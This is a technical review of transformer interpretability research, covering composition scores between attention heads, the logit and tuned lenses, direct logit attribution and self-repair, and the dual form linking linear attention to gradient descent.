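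The 144 terms that pair a head with itself add up to 9,216. That leaves at least 101,376 for the 20,592 ordered pairs of different heads, or an average share of at least 7.7%. The average for randomly oriented subspaces is 8.3%, so if the heads use all their dimensions equally, training can make them only slightly more separate on average than chance would. One arrangement that reaches the minimum has 12 orthogonal subspaces with 12 heads in each. Each head is then orthogonal to 132 others and shares its whole subspace with the other 11.

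MLP layers add to the crowding. Each has 3,072 neurons writing to 768 dimensions, so a single layer can write to every direction in the residual stream, including those that heads use.

The channel claim could still be true in a weaker form. A head's OV matrix can have rank 64 but put nearly all of its output into a few strong directions. If each head had only five such directions, the 144 heads would need 720 dimensions, leaving 48 of the 768 for everything else. Alternatively, two heads could write to the same direction but rarely at the same time, for instance if one responds to code and the other to French. A researcher can look for strong directions in the weights alone, but has to run the model on text to learn which signals occur together.

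### The composition score and its chance level

Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score to measure how far a later component reads the directions that an earlier one writes. If W is the earlier component's write matrix and R is the later component's read matrix,

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. When the earlier component is a head, W is its OV matrix. When the later one is a head, R is its QK matrix for K-composition, the transpose of that matrix for Q-composition, and its OV matrix for V-composition. In the two-number model used earlier to illustrate path expansion, the two heads have a V-composition score of 6/(2 × 3) = 1. The score drops to 0 when the second head reads the other number.

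Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, calls this score the coupling coefficient and rewrites its square as a weighted average:

C² = Σ_k Σ_l p_k q_l cos² θ_kl

Here p_k is the share of the reader's squared strength in its k-th direction, q_l is the writer's share in its l-th direction, and θ_kl is the angle between the two directions. If we randomly rotate either the reader's or the writer's directions, C² averages exactly 1/d for a stream of d dimensions. For single vectors, this is because the squared cosines between a vector and d perpendicular axes add up to one, so their average is 1/d. In GPT-2 small, the chance level of C² is 1/768, or a C of about 0.036.

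The range from 0 to 1 is misleading for heads, because only a pair of rank-one matrices can score 1. If a reader and a writer use the same 64 directions, all with equal strength, the reader receives everything the writer sends, but C is only 0.125. If the same two heads are oriented at random, the score is at chance level, but the reader still receives a twelfth of the squared length of a typical output. A score therefore has to be well below chance to count as evidence of separation.

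### Narrow channels in a known circuit

The clearest evidence for narrow channels comes from a circuit that researchers had already mapped in GPT-2 small. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". A mover head in the tenth layer copies a name to the output, and four earlier inhibition heads reduce its attention to the repeated name. *Talking Heads* used this circuit to test whether heads known to interact also have high composition scores.

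When the study computed composition scores on whole matrices, interacting heads did not score reliably higher than random ones. It then used singular value decomposition to split each OV matrix into 64 rank-one pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. In one inhibition head, a single piece composed with the mover head far more strongly than the others did, by five standard deviations. The other inhibition heads showed the same pattern, which suggests a one-dimensional channel for Q-composition. An earlier head that detects repeated tokens connected to the values of the inhibition heads through two pieces, which suggests a two-dimensional channel for V-composition.

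It found no such channel for K-composition, which it tested on a head that attends to the previous token and an induction head that uses its output. One likely reason is that the induction head needs more information. The inhibition heads only have to indicate whether to avoid the first name or the second, which takes one number, while an induction head needs the identity of the token before each position, out of 50,257 possible tokens.

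Editing the weights provided evidence for the narrow channels. Removing the best-connected piece from an inhibition head generally reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7% to 14%, although the effect was small in one of the four heads. Keeping only the best-connected piece of each inhibition head lowered the preference from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only each head's largest piece lowered it to 0.04. The directions in which a head writes most strongly are therefore not necessarily the ones that affect a particular component reading its output.

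Several heads can write to the same narrow channel. *Talking Heads* also found four other heads with pieces that compose strongly with the mover head's QK matrix. Removing one of these pieces hardly affected the choice of names, but scaling its output up or down did. The piece normally contributes little on these prompts, but it can still influence the choice.

Signals can also interfere within one channel. In another task, the prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one, and the model has to name the missing object. Three inhibition pieces span a three-dimensional space, and different regions of it direct the mover head to different items in the list. With nine or ten items, the regions become small and start to fragment. Moving the model's activations into the region for the correct item raised accuracy on lists of three from 64% to 86%. This intervention used knowledge of the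 answer, so it shows that the space can direct attention correctly, not that the model can find the right region unaided.

### Head pairs across seven models

Circuits that researchers already understand may be unusually tidy. Wang instead scored every pair of heads in seven open models, with the constant parts of normalisation folded into the weights. For each pair, Wang subtracted the chance level from C² and divided the result by the standard deviation that random rotation would produce. The table gives the percentage of pairs at least two standard deviations above chance, then the percentage at least two below.

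| Model | K-composition | Q-composition | V-composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
| GPT-2 medium | 54 / 28 | 62 / 20 | 25 / 58 |
| GPT-2 large | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40 / 39 | 48 / 33 | 24 / 57 |
| Pythia-160m | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
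| Pythia-6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

The random-weights row is the untrained control, and comparing the other rows with it shows that training gives heads a definite orientation relative to one another, but does not mainly separate them. For K- and Q-composition, more pairs are above chance than below in every model, whereas private channels should put most pairs far below chance and a few far above. In Pythia-6.9B, most heads compute their keys from directions that most earlier heads preferentially write to, which looks more like a shared medium than a set of private channels. V-composition fits private channels better, with at least half of all pairs below chance in every model. Wang calls the reason for this an open question.

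The below-chance pairs that Wang calls "avoidant" still overlap considerably. For one pair in GPT-2 small that Wang examines in detail, complete orthogonality would be 36 standard deviations below chance. The median "avoidant" pair in that model is 8 standard deviations below chance for K-composition and 10 for V-composition. If the pair Wang examined is typical, the squared score of a median "avoidant" pair is about 22% to 28% lower than chance. These deviations are statistically clear because random rotation produces so little variation.

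A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that training formed a connection between two particular heads. If many heads write to the same few directions and many others read from them, nearly every pair will score above chance. Wang's stricter test for individual connections compares each pair with others of the same type at the same distance in layers. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 candidates (3.7%) pass. The strongest K-composition writer into every induction head is the previous-token head that *Talking Heads* examined, so the score of the whole matrix can identify a real connection even when no single piece dominates it.

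The Pythia models use rotary positions, so they have a different QK matrix for each distance between tokens. Wang's formula contains no rotation, so the K and Q scores for these models describe a token attending to itself. Rotation does not affect the V scores.

The separation between subspaces varies with depth. In GPT-2 small, heads in layers 2 to 6 (counting from 0) tend to score above chance with heads in the next one to three layers, while heads in layers 7 to 11 mostly score below chance with one another. This fits what Csordás and colleagues found in much larger models, where late layers make largely independent adjustments to the prediction.

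The two kinds of deviation also appear at different times, with heads starting to read the directions that other heads write before they start to avoid any. After 1,000 of Pythia-160m's 143,000 training steps, 61% of pairs were above chance for K-composition and 73% for Q-composition, and none were below. By step 4,000, 17% of pairs were below chance for K-composition and 8% for Q-composition, and the K-composition figure reached 27% by the end of training. Pairs fell below chance earlier for V-composition, with 7% below at step 1,000, 45% at step 4,000 and 63% at the end. In Pythia-2.8B, the V-composition figures at the same three points were 0%, 9% and 50%.

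Among neurons, by contrast, training has aligned a small number and left most of the others at the level of interference that chance produces. The composition score for two neurons is the absolute cosine between one neuron's output vector and the other's input vector. GPT-2 small has about 623 million pairs of neurons in different layers. By chance, about 14 of these pairs would score at least 0.2, but Wang found 140,927. Of those, 2,066 scored at least 0.5, and the neurons in these pairs tended to be active together on ordinary text. The scores of the vast majority of pairs are distributed as they would be for random directions.

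### Whether heads share the same places

A composition score compares a writer with a reader, but interference also depends on whether two writers use the same directions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The paper compared five heads in the same layer that all help carry information forward from the previous token. It gave more weight to directions along which the model's activations vary, and compared the overlaps with those of random matrices weighted in the same way.

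The heads read from subspaces that overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly less, and wrote to subspaces that overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly more. Bushnaq and colleagues call these effects "very weak", yet their heading describes the subspaces as non-overlapping, even though random subspaces do overlap. If the widths of this model's heads add up to the width of its stream, as they do in GPT-2, the heads in one layer could have used completely orthogonal subspaces, but training did not produce that arrangement.

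The same study found that some attention behaviours are spread over several heads. It split the weight matrices into parts according to their effect on the output, and single parts often spanned multiple heads. One pair of parts directs attention to the previous punctuation mark or line break in almost every head of the layer. Where heads share a task like this, some overlap in what they write may serve that task instead of being interference, and a measure of geometric overlap cannot distinguish the two.

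### Removing a group of heads

Wang also tested whether the pattern of strong connections between heads identifies functional groups. A standard algorithm for finding groups in networks divided GPT-2 small's connected heads into five groups, one of which had 30 heads, including all five of the model's main induction heads. To test this group, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Random tokens are unpredictable the first time, so the drop in loss on the second block measures how well the model copies from its context.

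Replacing the outputs of the 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of this drop. Doing the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%. The five induction heads accounted for 60.8% and the other 25 heads for 72.9%, which add up to more than 100% because the effects overlap. The grouping, which Wang derived from the weights alone, therefore included heads that matter for copying but that a search for induction heads would have missed.

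The result is less clear in some of the five other models. In GPT-2 large, the group contained 184 heads, and removing it raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so it damaged much more than copying. In GPT-Neo-125M, removing the layer-matched control heads reduced copying ability by 97.1%, nearly as much as removing the group. In Pythia-2.8B, removing the layer-matched control heads reduced it by 90.5%, but half of those heads came from the group because some layers had too few heads outside it. Removing a control set drawn entirely from outside the group reduced copying ability by only 2.9%, compared with 97.1% for the group.

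This experiment tests whether copying needs the group, not whether the group is isolated. Wang did not remove the other groups to see whether copying survived. The division is also loose. Its modularity, the share of connections inside groups minus the share expected by chance, is 0.283. With five groups of these sizes, roughly half of the connections cross between groups. Grouping algorithms find groups even in random networks, so a moderate modularity does not by itself show that the groups are separate.

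### Two directions that carry more than copying

For every direction in the residual stream, Wang summed the squared composition scores with the query, key, value and output matrices of all heads, and with the embedding and unembedding matrices. From the ten perpendicular directions with the highest totals, Wang chose the two most closely tied to position compared with token identity, because induction heads depend on token order. Wang then removed these two directions from the input to every layer and to the unembedding.

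This removed 82% to 96% of copying in six models, but also raised the loss on ordinary text. Each cell in the table gives the share of copying removed, then the rise in loss in nats.

| Model | Wang's two directions | Two main directions of the activations | Two random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% / 1.6 | 87.4% / 7.0 | 0.2% / 0.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% / 3.4 | 88.5% / 7.7 | 1.3% / 0.1 |
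| GPT-2 large | 81.8% / 1.3 | 86.6% / 3.4 | 0.1% / 0.0 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% / 8.1 | 42.0% / 3.8 | 3.0% / 0.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% / 9.7 | 78.0% / 7.2 | 0.2% / 0.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% / 8.6 | 84.5% / 8.2 | 0.2% / 0.0 |

Even the smallest rise, 1.3 nats, multiplies perplexity by 3.7. In Pythia-2.8B, the loss after the deletion must be at least 9.7 nats, compared with 10.8 for guessing at random among about 50,000 tokens. The model has lost most of its ability to predict text, so its failure to copy is unsurprising. In GPT-2 small, removing the 30 heads reduced copying slightly more than removing the two directions did, but raised the loss by only 0.51 nats, about a third as much.

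Wang argues that copying itself fails, because the loss on the repeated block rises almost to the level of the first block. In GPT-2 small, the loss rose from 0.25 to 11.89 on the repeated block, but only from 12.56 to 12.84 on the first. However, the first block consists of random tokens, which even an intact model cannot predict, so its loss is a poor measure of general damage. On ordinary text, which is a better test, the damage is large.

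Wang's two directions are not uniquely important for copying, either. In GPT-2 medium and large, removing the two directions along which activations vary most destroyed more copying, though it also raised loss on ordinary text more. In Pythia-2.8B, removing the two main directions of position-related activity destroyed 87.9% of copying and raised loss on ordinary text by 6.5 nats. That was more copying destroyed, and a smaller rise in loss, than from removing Wang's two directions. Wang left GPT-Neo-125M out of the comparison because removing two random directions destroyed 60% to 98% of its copying.

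Wang's selection method is unlikely to find a private channel because it starts with the directions that the most components read and write. The experiment is better evidence for a small shared subspace that many functions, including copying, depend on. Such a subspace would explain both the high K- and Q-composition scores and the damage to ordinary text.

### Interference weights

Composition scores describe what the weights permit, which Wang calls "potential connectivity, not traffic". *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* went further by measuring how individual virtual weights affect a model's predictions. In that paper, an interference weight is a virtual weight that connects interpretable parts of the model but is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

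The study used a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no normalisation. To make the MLP layer easier to interpret, it trained a transcoder, a second network that imitates the layer using 4,096 features. It then wrote out the 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. The transformer has only 2.9 million parameters, so training cannot raise one useful virtual weight without changing many others.

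To complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model must predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" on the direct path favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse. The model still predicts "E" because all three of its paths (direct, attention and MLP) give "E" a fairly high score. None of them ranks it first, but it has the highest total when the scores are added. Here the model limits interference by summing many signals without separating them.

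The study scored each weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how far the model's output probabilities would move if the weight were zero. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so it is negative for harmful weights. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful but about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from the same token. In another example, a feature that responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words had its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script.

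The size of a weight was therefore often a poor guide to its importance, although a feature for Chinese text had large weights that made obvious sense. Ranking weights by effectiveness worked better, and the earlier pruning result used this ranking. Removing 70% of the weights increased the loss by 0.01 nats, and removing 85% increased it by 0.07 nats. Performance was much worse with only 1% of the weights left, about as many as the original model has parameters.

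In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% reduced the loss on average, about 40% increased it and the rest had no effect. Many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The weights with the largest effects were all helpful, and the total benefit of the helpful weights in the sample was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones. Interference in this model is therefore common but does little harm by comparison. The model had seen only about 98 million tokens and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of the harmful weights.

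These results affect how to interpret composition scores. A strong virtual weight may connect signals that never occur together, or other paths may outweigh its effect. The study also mentions earlier observations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, in which many virtual weights went unused over millions of tokens because the two features they connect were never active at the same time. This directly supports the weaker form of the channel claim, in which signals share directions but are active at different times.

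### Whether information persists until something deletes it

Elhage and colleagues claim that information persists until another layer deletes it. This is exactly true of the sum, but overlapping outputs can still make a signal unreadable. Suppose a head in GPT-2 small's first layer writes a signal of strength 1 along some direction, and another 132 heads and 12 MLP layers then add to the stream. If each writes a vector of length 1 in a random direction, the formula given earlier for overlapping features gives a disturbance of about √(144/768) = 0.43. If each writes a vector of length 3, the disturbance is 1.3, which is larger than the signal, even though no layer has deleted anything. How long information remains readable therefore depends on how large later outputs are and whether they overlap with its direction.

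By Wang's scores, heads and neurons in every layer of GPT-2 small read the embedding's directions more than chance would predict. For neurons, the tendency grows with depth. The percentage of neurons above chance exceeds the percentage below it by 8 points in the first layer and 88 in the last. This doesn't establish that the original tokens stay readable, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Late neurons that read these directions may be responding to the developing prediction instead of the original token.

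### What patching a subspace can prove

Researchers often test a proposed channel by patching it. They run the model on two prompts and replace the part of one run's activations that lies in the chosen subspace with the corresponding part from the other run. If the output changes as expected, they conclude that the subspace carries the information. According to *Talking Heads*, Makelov and colleagues argue that this method is prone to a "subspace illusion", in which the patch's effect is misleading.

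A stream with two numbers can show how such an illusion arises. Suppose the first number is 1 in a run where the model should choose the first name and −1 in a run where it should choose the second, but no later component reads it. Later components do read the second number, which is 0 in both runs. Patching along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 from the second run into the first changes the stream from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The output can then change because the second number is no longer 0, even though that number carried no information about the names until the patch created a connection that the model does not use.

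*Talking Heads* answers the objection with its own patching results. Patching the inhibition channel removed 97.5% of the logit difference between the two names and switched the answer in 35% of cases. A baseline from Makelov and colleagues scored −8% and 0% on the same measures, and a direction they had optimised for the purpose scored 111.5% and 45.1%. The channel can therefore control the output, but these results don't rule out an illusion, since an illusory direction can also have a large effect.

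The weight edits are stronger evidence. Removing the best-connected pieces of the inhibition heads weakened the mover head's preference for the correct name, so the model uses those directions even without patching. In the two-number example, removing the second number would change nothing, because it is 0 in every ordinary run. The directions also came from a singular value decomposition of the weights, rather than from a search for whatever would change the output most.

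## From a component's contribution to its role in the prediction

To test a component by patching or editing it, researchers have to run the model again for each change. With the residual sum, they can use one ordinary run to calculate how much every component adds directly to every logit.

### Splitting a logit into terms

Let r be the final residual stream at one position in GPT-2 small, and σ its normalisation scale. Let w_t be the unembedding vector for token t, with the gain and mean subtraction of the last normalisation folded in, and b_t a constant that comes from the normalisation's offset. The logit of t is (w_t · r)/σ + b_t. Since r is the sum of the component outputs c_k,

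logit_t = Σ_k (w_t · c_k)/σ + b_t

Researchers call this direct logit attribution. GPT-2 small has 158 such terms, plus some constants from biases. With the scale σ fixed at its recorded value, they add up to the real logit whatever the weights are, so this is a conditional identity. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) derives the method from the premise that the final logit is a linear function of the summed layer outputs, which is true only when σ is fixed.

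A component's contribution to one token's logit means little by itself, because a component that adds the same amount to every logit doesn't promote any token over the others. Confidence neurons come close to doing this. Researchers therefore subtract the component's average contribution across the vocabulary, or compare its contributions to two candidate tokens.

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the same final readout to the stream h at an earlier layer:

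lens_t = (w_t · h)/σ_h + b_t

where σ_h is the scale of h itself. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive it by writing the model's real logits as the readout of h plus the outputs of all later layers, then setting those outputs to zero. The lens therefore gives exactly the logits of a shortened model whose later layers write nothing. It is also a running total of the direct logit attribution terms, apart from the constant b_t and a factor of σ/σ_h that is the same for every token.

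*Darkness Visible* (2026) examines a 12-layer model in which "Lincoln" is the top prediction after "Abraham" from the first layer onwards. In another prompt, "moon" overtakes "planet" only at the eleventh layer's MLP.

People who use these readouts usually add at least one of three claims, and the algebra supports none of them:

- The stream in the middle of the network already uses the output layer's coordinates, so the lens shows the model's prediction so far.
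- A component with a large term for a token promotes that token.
- Removing the component would lower the token's logit by the size of its term.

### Whether middle layers use the output's coordinates

Whatever an early layer writes reaches the unembedding unless something cancels it. But an early layer doesn't have to write its results along the directions that the unembedding assigns to tokens. It could store an answer along another direction for a later MLP layer to translate, and the shortened model, which lacks that MLP layer, would then output nonsense.

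Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other families of open models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even when the readout included the model's last layer. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers.

They also checked whether the lens favours particular tokens by comparing its average probabilities over a large sample of text with those of the model's real output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The same comparison between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which is about 75 times larger, gives 0.0068 bits.

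Their alternative, the tuned lens, replaces h with A h + b before the readout. For each layer, they trained the matrix A and the vector b so that the readout matched the model's own final probabilities, leaving the model and its unembedding unchanged. The vector can approximate the average output of the skipped layers, and the matrix can translate between coordinates. The tuned lens had much less bias and predicted text better than the logit lens in every model family they tested.

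In Pythia 12B, a map trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on nearby layers, but it did worse on layers whose activations varied in a different pattern. The coordinates in these models therefore change gradually with depth, and the middle layers' activations are not yet in the output's coordinates.

*Darkness Visible* compared the two lenses on 204,800 tokens. The table gives the percentage of tokens for which the top prediction was correct.

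| Read after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Layer 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| Layer 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Layer 12 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a larger gap in the middle layers, where a learned map raised decoding accuracy from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36. If the middle layers use different directions from the output layer, that difference comes from training. The paper instead attributes the logit lens's failure to the stream's lack of a privileged basis, which supposedly leaves the middle layers in a rotated frame. But the rotation symmetry rotates the unembedding along with every layer, so it can't change the logit lens's readings.

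A trained map could also predict the final answer from signals that the model does not use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched layer 18 of Pythia 410M for the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens. They erased each direction from the model's stream by setting its value to the average. A direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a strong influence on the lens but a weak one on the model.

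*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tested another possible artefact, that the tuned lens shows frequent words at early layers only because its training favoured them. Changing how often the lens's maps were updated on those words did not change the results. Even so, an accurate reading shows only that a linear map can predict the final output from the middle of the network, and the later layers may still have to compute that output.

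The tuned lens does not always help. *LatentLens* (2026) applied both lenses to image tokens in four pairings of a language model with a vision model. The share of interpretable tokens was 1.8 percentage points higher with the tuned lens in one pairing and lower in the other three. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that switching to a tuned lens changed little in an exploratory check on 100 prompts. How far the coordinates drift evidently depends on the model and the input.

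A newer method, the Jacobian lens, uses an averaged matrix of derivatives instead of a trained map. The software project *JLence* reproduces it on open Qwen and Gemma models.

### Terms that cancel

Suppose three components write to the logit of one token, with the normalisation scale fixed. A adds 3, B erases 2.5 of it and C adds 1, for a total of 1.5. What happens when a researcher removes A depends on whether B's output is a response to A's:

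| Component | Normal run | A removed, B responds to A | A removed, B does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logit | 1.5 | 1 | −1.5 |

The logit falls by 0.5 if B responds to A, and by 3 if it does not. Direct logit attribution gives the same three terms for both networks, so it cannot distinguish them. If B does respond, A's term of 3 greatly overstates A's effect on the token's logit.

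Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case like this in a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional stream. To track how much of a head's output b remains in the stream a, they calculated the projection ratio, (a · b)/|b|². For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention heads reduced it to 0.12. Six of those eight heads wrote in the direction opposite to the first-layer head's output, and together erased a median of 90.7% of it.

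To check whether these heads were responding to the first head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the input to their value matrices. The ratio then stayed at 0.91 after the third layer's attention. They conclude that about 85% of the erasure depends on these heads reading the first head's output.

The erasure also appeared in the logits. Janiak and colleagues compared the first head's terms with the erasing heads' terms for the model's top two predictions, at every position in 30 text samples. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that responded to the first head. The two sets of terms had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution.

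Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts for which the first head's term would be misleading. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". According to direct logit attribution, the head favours "bottom" over "top". But when they fed the head unrelated text, its term hardly changed, while the same test strongly affected four other heads with large terms. They infer that the head does not directly contribute to these predictions.

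The prompts alone do not establish this, because a head that favours "bottom" regardless of context still raises that token's logit unless something cancels the effect. The argument therefore also depends on the evidence of erasure. Janiak and colleagues chose the four tokens because they align with the head's output. The result shows that a large term can be misleading, but it comes from one head in a small model and does not show how often this happens.

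### Removing a component from a larger model

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared each layer's term with the effect of removing that layer in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that each ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. They calculated each layer's term for the model's most likely answer, then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the answer's logit fell.

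For most layers and prompts, removing a layer lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct term. If later layers only built on its output, the logit should fall by at least that much. Removing attention layer 18, for example, made attention layer 20 add more to the same logit. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, these changes made up for about 70% of the lost term. Early layers had almost no direct term, but removing them had a large effect because other layers depend on them.

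McGrath and colleagues use a formula to distinguish two kinds of compensation. In it, a component writes x, which normally equals u, and later layers add f, so the output is x + f.

- In erasure, f is always −x. The output is 0 with or without the component.
- In self-repair, f is 0 while x equals u, and becomes u if x is removed. The output is u either way.

In both cases the component has a term of u, and removing the component leaves the output unchanged. In erasure, the component never contributed to the output, but in self-repair it supplied all of the output until a backup took over. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to compare the later terms before and after the removal.

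*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied single heads on ordinary text in several model families. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own term. If replacing a head lowers its term by 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the self-repair exceeded the loss, and the correct token's logit rose. For some heads with large terms, the term had no clear relationship to the effect of removing the head.

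Part of the compensation came from neurons that behave like component B and cancel less once the head is removed. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Llama-7B on the 2% of tokens where its term was largest. On more than 40% of these tokens, a single neuron in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the term. Different neurons did this on different prompts.

### Normalisation's share of self-repair

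Self-repair can occur even when no component reads the missing head's output. In the Pythia models, the attention and MLP layers of a block run in parallel, so only the final normalisation follows the last layer's heads. If S and S′ are the normalisation scales before and after the removal of such a head, Rushing and Nanda show that

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's term

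Suppose the logit is 10 above the vocabulary's average, the head's term is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets 0.19 of the 0.5, even though no other component's output changes.

This equation holds for any weights, but training determines whether the scale shrinks. Subtracting an output c from a stream r shortens the stream only if 2(r · c) is greater than |c|², which requires the output to point broadly the same way as the stream. Rushing and Nanda tested one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its term was largest. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros.

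Rushing and Nanda summarise normalisation's share of self-repair as "possibly 30%", but they calculate this figure by dividing by the head's term instead of by the total self-repair. The measurement covers only the tokens where each head's term is largest, and it caps each token's share between 0% and 100%. They note that, because of the cap, the figure could mean that normalisation makes up for more than the whole term in 30% of cases. They treat the figure as a sign that the effect exists, which seems the right reading. The 49% gap that Baroni and colleagues found in GPT-2 small comes from the same rescaling.

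### Backup heads in the name circuit

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured self-repair in the circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It removed the three main mover heads and recalculated the other heads' terms with the new run's normalisation scale. The figures are each group's contribution to the logit difference between the correct and repeated names.

| Heads | Intact model | Main mover heads removed |
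|---|---|---|
| 3 main mover heads | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 known backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| All heads | 2.31 | 2.07 |

Removing terms that contributed 2.52 lowered the heads' total by only 0.24. The known backups accounted for just under half of the compensation. The rest came from the other 133 heads, whose contribution to the correct name went from negative to positive. These totals exclude the MLP layers.

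Imperfect self-repair may do little harm when a researcher only wants to find which components matter. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even if removal understates their effects. Self-repair is a more serious problem for claims about the exact size of a component's effect. Removing a component can also produce activations that no text would produce, which may account for some apparent self-repair. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation scale during the experiment, or replacing activations with something other than zeros.

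### How recent work uses the readouts

Recent papers still use the logit lens widely, but many limit what they infer from it. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, applies the lens only to the last ten layers because readings from earlier layers can be unreliable. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) found that models given speech form something like a transcript in their middle layers. The paper cautions that the lens detects only information aligned with the output layer, and that the experiments do not show that the models use the transcript.

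*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) applies the lens to looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. It reads the stream after each full pass, where the model normally applies its own readout, so mismatched coordinates are less of a concern than in the middle of an ordinary network. The paper still calls the readings "representational rather than causal evidence".

The lens can also help locate where a model erases information. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reads the stream before each attention and MLP layer to find where models lose the correct answer when counting characters. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite a middle layer's top token, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token.

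Other studies check direct logit attribution by removing the component. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) examined a model that places digits in a grid. According to the attribution, certain heads lower the logits of digits already present in a particular row, column or box. The study then replaced these heads' outputs with their averages. For a head that covers columns 4 to 6, this changed the target logits by 1.43 and the control logits by −0.17, which agrees with the attribution.

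## Equivalences offered as explanations, from in-context learning to memory

Direct logit attribution rewrites a prediction as a sum of terms. Other rewritings treat part of a transformer as equivalent to a familiar method, such as gradient descent or a lookup in memory. The mathematics is usually correct under its stated conditions, but finding out whether it also explains what trained models do requires a test that the explanation could fail.

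Much of this work concerns in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. After seeing a few film reviews labelled positive or negative, a model can label the next one without any change to its weights. Gradient descent also learns from examples, but by changing weights. Some researchers argue that in-context learning is gradient descent carried out inside a single pass through the network.

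### The dual form of linear attention

The argument starts from linear attention, a simplified attention layer without softmax. Write q for the query vector, and k_i and v_i for the key and value at position i. Each position's weight is just k_i · q, so the output is

Σ_i v_i (k_i · q) = (Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ) q

On the right, the context has become a matrix that multiplies the query.

Now take an ordinary linear layer with weights W_0 and train it with one step of gradient descent. For a training input x_i, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is g_i x_iᵀ, where g_i is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. With a learning rate of η, and writing e_i for −η g_i, the layer after training computes

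(W_0 + Σ_i e_i x_iᵀ) x = W_0 x + Σ_i e_i (x_i · x)

The last term is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys, the error signals e_i as values, and the new input as the query. This is called the dual form.

For example, suppose a model predicts y = wx, starts with w = 0 and sees two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4). With squared error, the error signal is the learning rate times the gap between target and prediction. A learning rate of 0.1 gives error signals of 0.2 and 0.4, so w becomes 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1. The prediction for an input of 3 is then 3. Linear attention computes the same prediction without changing w, as 0.2 × (1 × 3) + 0.4 × (2 × 3) = 3.

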